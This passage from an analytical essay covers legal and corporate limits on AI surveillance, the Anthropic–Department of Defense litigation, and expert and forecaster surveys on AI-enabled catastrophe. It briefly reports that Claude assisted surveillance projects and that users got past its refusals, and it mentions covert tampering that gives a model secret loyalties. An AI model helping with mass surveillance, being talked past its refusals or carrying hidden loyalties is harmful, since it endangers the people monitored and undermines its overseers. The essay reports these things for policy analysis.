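- building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras
- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from their profile or personality
- live identification of people by face or other bodily features in public places for police purposes, with exceptions

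The exceptions allow police to look for missing people and victims of crimes such as trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. Police normally need approval from a court or an independent authority first, and national law must allow the search.

The exemption for national security is much wider, covering any system that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. A government could classify the monitoring of protesters as national security, and its opponents would have to challenge that in court. Police can also search recorded footage under looser conditions, because the ban covers only live identification, and this may be enough to find everyone who attended a march.

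Penalties are uneven too. A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each member state decides how far its own public authorities can be fined. The bans have applied for less than two years, too short a time to know whether they would stop a government determined to evade them.

Company policies can limit governments that no court restrains. Anthropic banned the Malian consultant and the Iranian units, whom their own authorities were unlikely to prosecute. But Claude had already helped them, and users in several surveillance cases got past its refusals. Companies also change their rules for government customers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic loosened its terms for national security work but kept its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare"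 and "mass surveillance of Americans".

| Rule | Largest gap | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | National security and military systems | National authorities and courts |
| Company usage policies | Harmful work that looks like ordinary programming | The company |
| Anthropic's terms for US national security customers | Mass surveillance of people who are not Americans | The company, while the government remains a customer |

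### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested whether a company could hold a government to such terms. The Department had used Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording, and the company refused on 26 February.

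In early March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This label lets the government exclude companies whose products might expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The Department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems.

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations as illegal retaliation for the company's speech (EFF, *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, 2026). *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide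 ban on Anthropic.

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. The appeals court decided only that the Department could exclude a supplier that set limits on the use of AI for mass surveillance. Neither ruling decided whether the government may use AI for that purpose.

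Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The case was still open in November, and the Department's exclusion of Claude remains in effect. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

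The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic's clause adds little unless it forbids some forms of mass surveillance that the law allows.

Existing law probably permits some uses of AI for mass surveillance. A report for the US Director of National Intelligence, made public in 2023, acknowledged that intelligence agencies buy large amounts of commercially available information about Americans. An analyst could once do little with millions of such records, but a language model could combine them into a profile of each person. People could reasonably call that mass surveillance even if no agency had broken a law.

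Anthropic has given two reasons for its limit. According to the judge's summary in her earlier order, reproduced in the forum post *anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*, the company's position was that Claude was not ready to be used safely for mass surveillance of Americans. The company has also said that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Better models would remove the objection about readiness but make the one about rights more pressing.

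Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, objects to private control over military decisions. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but argues that the armed forces face too much uncertainty if a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful uses. Nobody elected Anthropic, and a company with different views could use the same power to obstruct a policy that most voters supported.

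EFF, a digital rights group, took Anthropic's side in court but shares part of this concern. It does not want a few powerful people to settle the limits of surveillance in private contract negotiations, and it blames Congress for failing to pass privacy laws that would bind every agency and supplier. Without such laws, the protection lasts only as long as companies are willing to refuse. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, which could discourage other companies from refusing the same demand.

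## What experts and forecasters believe

AI is not known to have made a mass-casualty chemical attack possible, and no government has used it to make a tyranny permanent. Past events therefore can't show how likely either is, so researchers have also surveyed AI scientists, weapons specialists and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. On some questions, the typical answers of two groups differ by a factor of a hundred.

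### What the international report concludes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes closest to a common expert position. Its writers include people who disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to comment on the drafts. The writers conclude that AI systems can provide detailed information relevant to making biological and chemical weapons, but that it is very uncertain how much this raises the overall risk. They also find it hard to judge how much practical barriers still hinder attackers. Some experts they cite think AI makes these weapons somewhat easier to develop than the internet alone does, while others stress the remaining barriers, and the two views may be compatible.

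This uncertainty is hard to reduce because researchers who tested AI on real weapons work could accidentally violate national security laws or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. They often use harmless substitute tasks instead. Governments also keep much of the relevant data secret. The writers considered only evidence published before December 2025, which excluded the largest trials of novices using AI.

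The section on loss of control discusses human extinction and notes that some experts consider it plausible. The section on weapons doesn't mention extinction, but that doesn't mean it has been ruled out. That section is mostly about whether AI helps people make weapons, and says little about how many people those weapons could kill.

The report has no section on surveillance. For 2026 the writers narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI's abilities and left out privacy, which the 2025 edition had covered. The lack of a surveillance section is therefore not evidence that they think surveillance is a small risk. They do mention a related danger, that a person or small group could tamper with a highly capable model and gain covert influence over its behaviour. This resembles the secret loyalties in *AI-enabled coups*. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote that paper, were also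 in the report's writing group.

### What AI researchers worried about in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023, the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. The team contacted people who had published at six leading venues in 2022. Of the 18,459 with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied.

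The response rate was low, so the survey may overrepresent researchers who were worried about AI. The invitations were deliberately vague about the subject and offered everyone $50, which should have reduced this problem. In the journal version of the paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. Researchers with over 1,000 citations were less likely to take part, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), but seniority made little difference to views on extremely bad outcomes.

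The team asked 1,345 of the respondents how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. 73% thought AI letting "dangerous groups make powerful tools", such as engineered viruses, deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The same share said this about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Both ranked below the spread of false information (86%) and the manipulation of public opinion (79%).

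This ranking shows why concern is a poor measure of existential risk. False information came first, though few people expect fake videos to end humanity. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have rated a scenario highly because it seemed likely, disastrous, or both.

Other questions asked directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

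| What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause it | 5% | 16.2% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The mean in the second row is higher than the mean in the first, so subtracting one from the other can't give the risk from misuse. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them together. AI Impacts gave each question to a different random group, and a gap this large between the means would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so the wording evidently influenced the answers. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme example, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending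 on how researchers asked. People who first saw the odds of some other rare events gave much lower figures.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, and its *FAQ* lists the results as "coming soon". The 2023 figures may not reflect current opinion. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which respondents gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier.

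### Experts against superforecasters

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the chances of catastrophe and of human extinction by 2100. Catastrophe meant the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives each group's median estimates.

| Cause | Catastrophe: experts | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts | Extinction: superforecasters |
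|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| AI | 12% | 2.1% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Any cause | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

For engineered pathogens, experts and superforecasters differ less than fourfold on the probability of catastrophe but a hundredfold on the probability of extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe suggests that, roughly, one such catastrophe in three would kill everybody by the experts' figures, and about one in 80 by the superforecasters'. The groups disagree mainly about whether anyone would survive, which is also where Thorstad challenges Ord. Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30, is about three times the experts' median for extinction and more than 300 times the superforecasters'.

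The participants debated for months, and the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments, but few people changed their minds much. Each group's forecasts have a weakness. People who already fear a particular disaster may be more likely to become experts on it. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record of forecasting events up to a century away.

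Some of the shorter-term forecasts have already failed. The median expert expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad around 2030, and the median superforecaster around 2035. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. These misses are a reason to doubt both groups' forecasts about AI, especially the superforecasters', but they are little evidence of which group is right about pathogens.

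Neither AI Impacts nor the tournament's organisers asked about chemical weapons. AI Impacts used viruses as the example in its survey, and the tournament's main questions covered pathogens, nuclear weapons and AI. The tournament therefore provides no forecast for chemical weapons, which is understandable given how many chemical attacks it would take to kill a tenth of humanity. It provides none for a permanent tyranny either, because its definitions count only deaths.

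A newer study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, bears more directly on surveillance. Participants forecast how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. The median expert and the median superforecaster expected little change overall. But the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progressed rapidly, two of today's eight largest democracies would become authoritarian, bringing the total to at least four. Participants who gave higher numbers argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

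Hundreds of millions of people could lose their freedom in such a change, but a count of regimes in 2040 cannot show whether any of those regimes would be permanent. The 25% also includes democracies that would have failed even without AI.

### Judging an attack piece by piece

Experts can also estimate the parts of a risk separately. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) examines how wars other than those between great powers might affect catastrophic terrorism. It divides the danger roughly like this:

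expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

The paper judges it "likely or probable" that more of these wars would increase the expected harm. The main reasons are that AI capabilities would spread to armed groups and that AI would help those groups plan. The paper rates a third reason, that AI would help attackers coordinate, as less certain. Because the three factors multiply, a 20% rise in each would raise expected harm by 73%.

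However, "likely" here describes the direction of the change and gives little indication of its size. The conclusion would fit a rise from one expected death a year to two, or from 1,000 to 2,000. The paper acknowledges that the effect could be smaller than its assessment or much larger, especially for biological attacks.

*Dark Speculation* (2025) describes an imagined attack as a series of events, much as an American terrorism insurance programme gives insurers a hypothetical attack and asks them to estimate their losses. This makes the assumptions easier to criticise, but a detailed story can seem more likely than it is, since it comes true only if every event in it happens. The paper's bioweapons example also relies on the 2022 experiment in which drug-design software proposed nerve agents, even though nerve agents are chemical weapons.

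### Nine predictions about the first attack

In October 2026, the Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* by Stephen Casper and colleagues. One of them, Antonia Juelich, had interviewed the former Boko Haram members. In a pre-mortem, people suppose that a plan has failed and work out what could have caused the failure. Casper and his colleagues ask how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. They finish with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur.

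The predictions are about how an attack will happen, so nobody can properly check them until one does, and ten years without an attack would not refute them. After an attack, investigators would have to agree that it was "major" and that AI had enabled it. The dispute over how much chatbots contributed to recent plots suggests that reaching agreement could take years.

After an attack, some predictions would be much easier to check than others. If the police seized the attackers' computers, they could probably find out which model the attackers had used. It would be harder to show that a different decision by the developer would have prevented the attack, because the attackers might have switched to another model. A single attack would also test only some predictions. If the first major attack were a cyberattack, it would reveal very little about chemical weapons.

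The exercise can still be useful before anything happens. A developer or government that recognises one of its own practices among the mistakes can correct it without knowing how likely an attack is.

### Slow institutions and the case for resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who contributed to the international report, have since set out their own position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They announce a new research organisation and place themselves between two camps. The first, in which they put many heads of AI companies and some of the industry's strongest critics, expects superintelligence to overcome every practical obstacle. The second wants to protect existing institutions and make the technology fit them.

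Kapoor and colleagues consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. Narayanan and Kapoor had developed this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they describe even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies.

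They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think aligning models or limiting who has them will be enough. They want a broad range of defences and call resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it, the most neglected. It would include detectors, antidotes and trained ambulance crews for a chemical attack, and independent courts and a free press to guard against a would-be tyrant.

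Hendrycks and colleagues are much more worried about misuse. They argue that engineered pandemics could threaten humanity's existence, and that attackers would have an advantage over defenders. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a group like Aum Shinrikyo, which killed people with nerve agents, could do far more damage with AI, but the damage it describes comes from pathogens.

The two sides may therefore disagree less about chemical weapons than about biological ones. Making a chemical weapon involves the sort of practical obstacles Kapoor and colleagues emphasise, and good preparation can limit the deaths from an attack that does not spread. Preparation also helps against a pandemic, but it has to work faster and nearly everywhere.

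Slow institutions are only partly reassuring, though. A drug company needs regulators, doctors and patients to cooperate, whereas an attacker needs materials and perhaps a few helpers. Institutions that are slow to adopt AI may be as slow to build defences against it. This strengthens the case for starting on resilience early but weakens the hope that slow change will protect people in the meantime. Security services can also move quickly, as Mali's did when one consultant built its surveillance platform. A tyrant would try to take over the courts and the press, so they have to be made resilient before he gains power.

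Kapoor and colleagues set out a research agenda and do not estimate the chance of a catastrophe, so someone could accept most of their argument and still count engineered pandemics as an existential risk. Support for resilience is fairly broad. In a 2026 survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, the vast majority of the technology experts who responded called for a highly coordinated "resilience infrastructure". They had in mind the widespread adoption of AI in general, not weapons in particular.

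### What opinion can add before anything has happened

A large survey contains less information than its size suggests if the respondents tend to make the same mistakes. When every pair of respondents has the same correlation r between their errors, a survey of n people is worth about

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

independent opinions. If r were only 0.1, the 1,345 researchers who rated the 11 scenarios would be worth about ten. Experts on AI misuse read the same few trials and the same essays, so some correlation is inevitable. Written assessments overlap too. The brief by Byman and Subrahmanian for CSIS quotes a judgement from *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, that claims about AI and terrorism often come from speculative worst cases. Anyone who counted the two as separate votes on that point would be counting one opinion twice.

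Opinions are still worth collecting because governments have to decide how much to spend on prevention before a disaster gives them any data. A single number is usually the least useful result. The tournament was more useful for showing where participants disagreed about pathogens. Researchers can now investigate that disagreement by studying how isolated groups might survive a pandemic. Conditional forecasts, such as the one about democracies under rapid AI progress, also indicate which developments would worry experts more.

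For chemical weapons, forecasters could start with questions about events common enough to test their judgement, such as how many chemical plots police will uncover each year and in what share of them the plotters will have used AI. They could then estimate how those numbers would change if open-weight models improved or governments tightened controls on ingredients. A good record on such questions would be a better reason to listen to a forecaster than a job title, though it would not prove that the forecaster could foresee a far larger attack.
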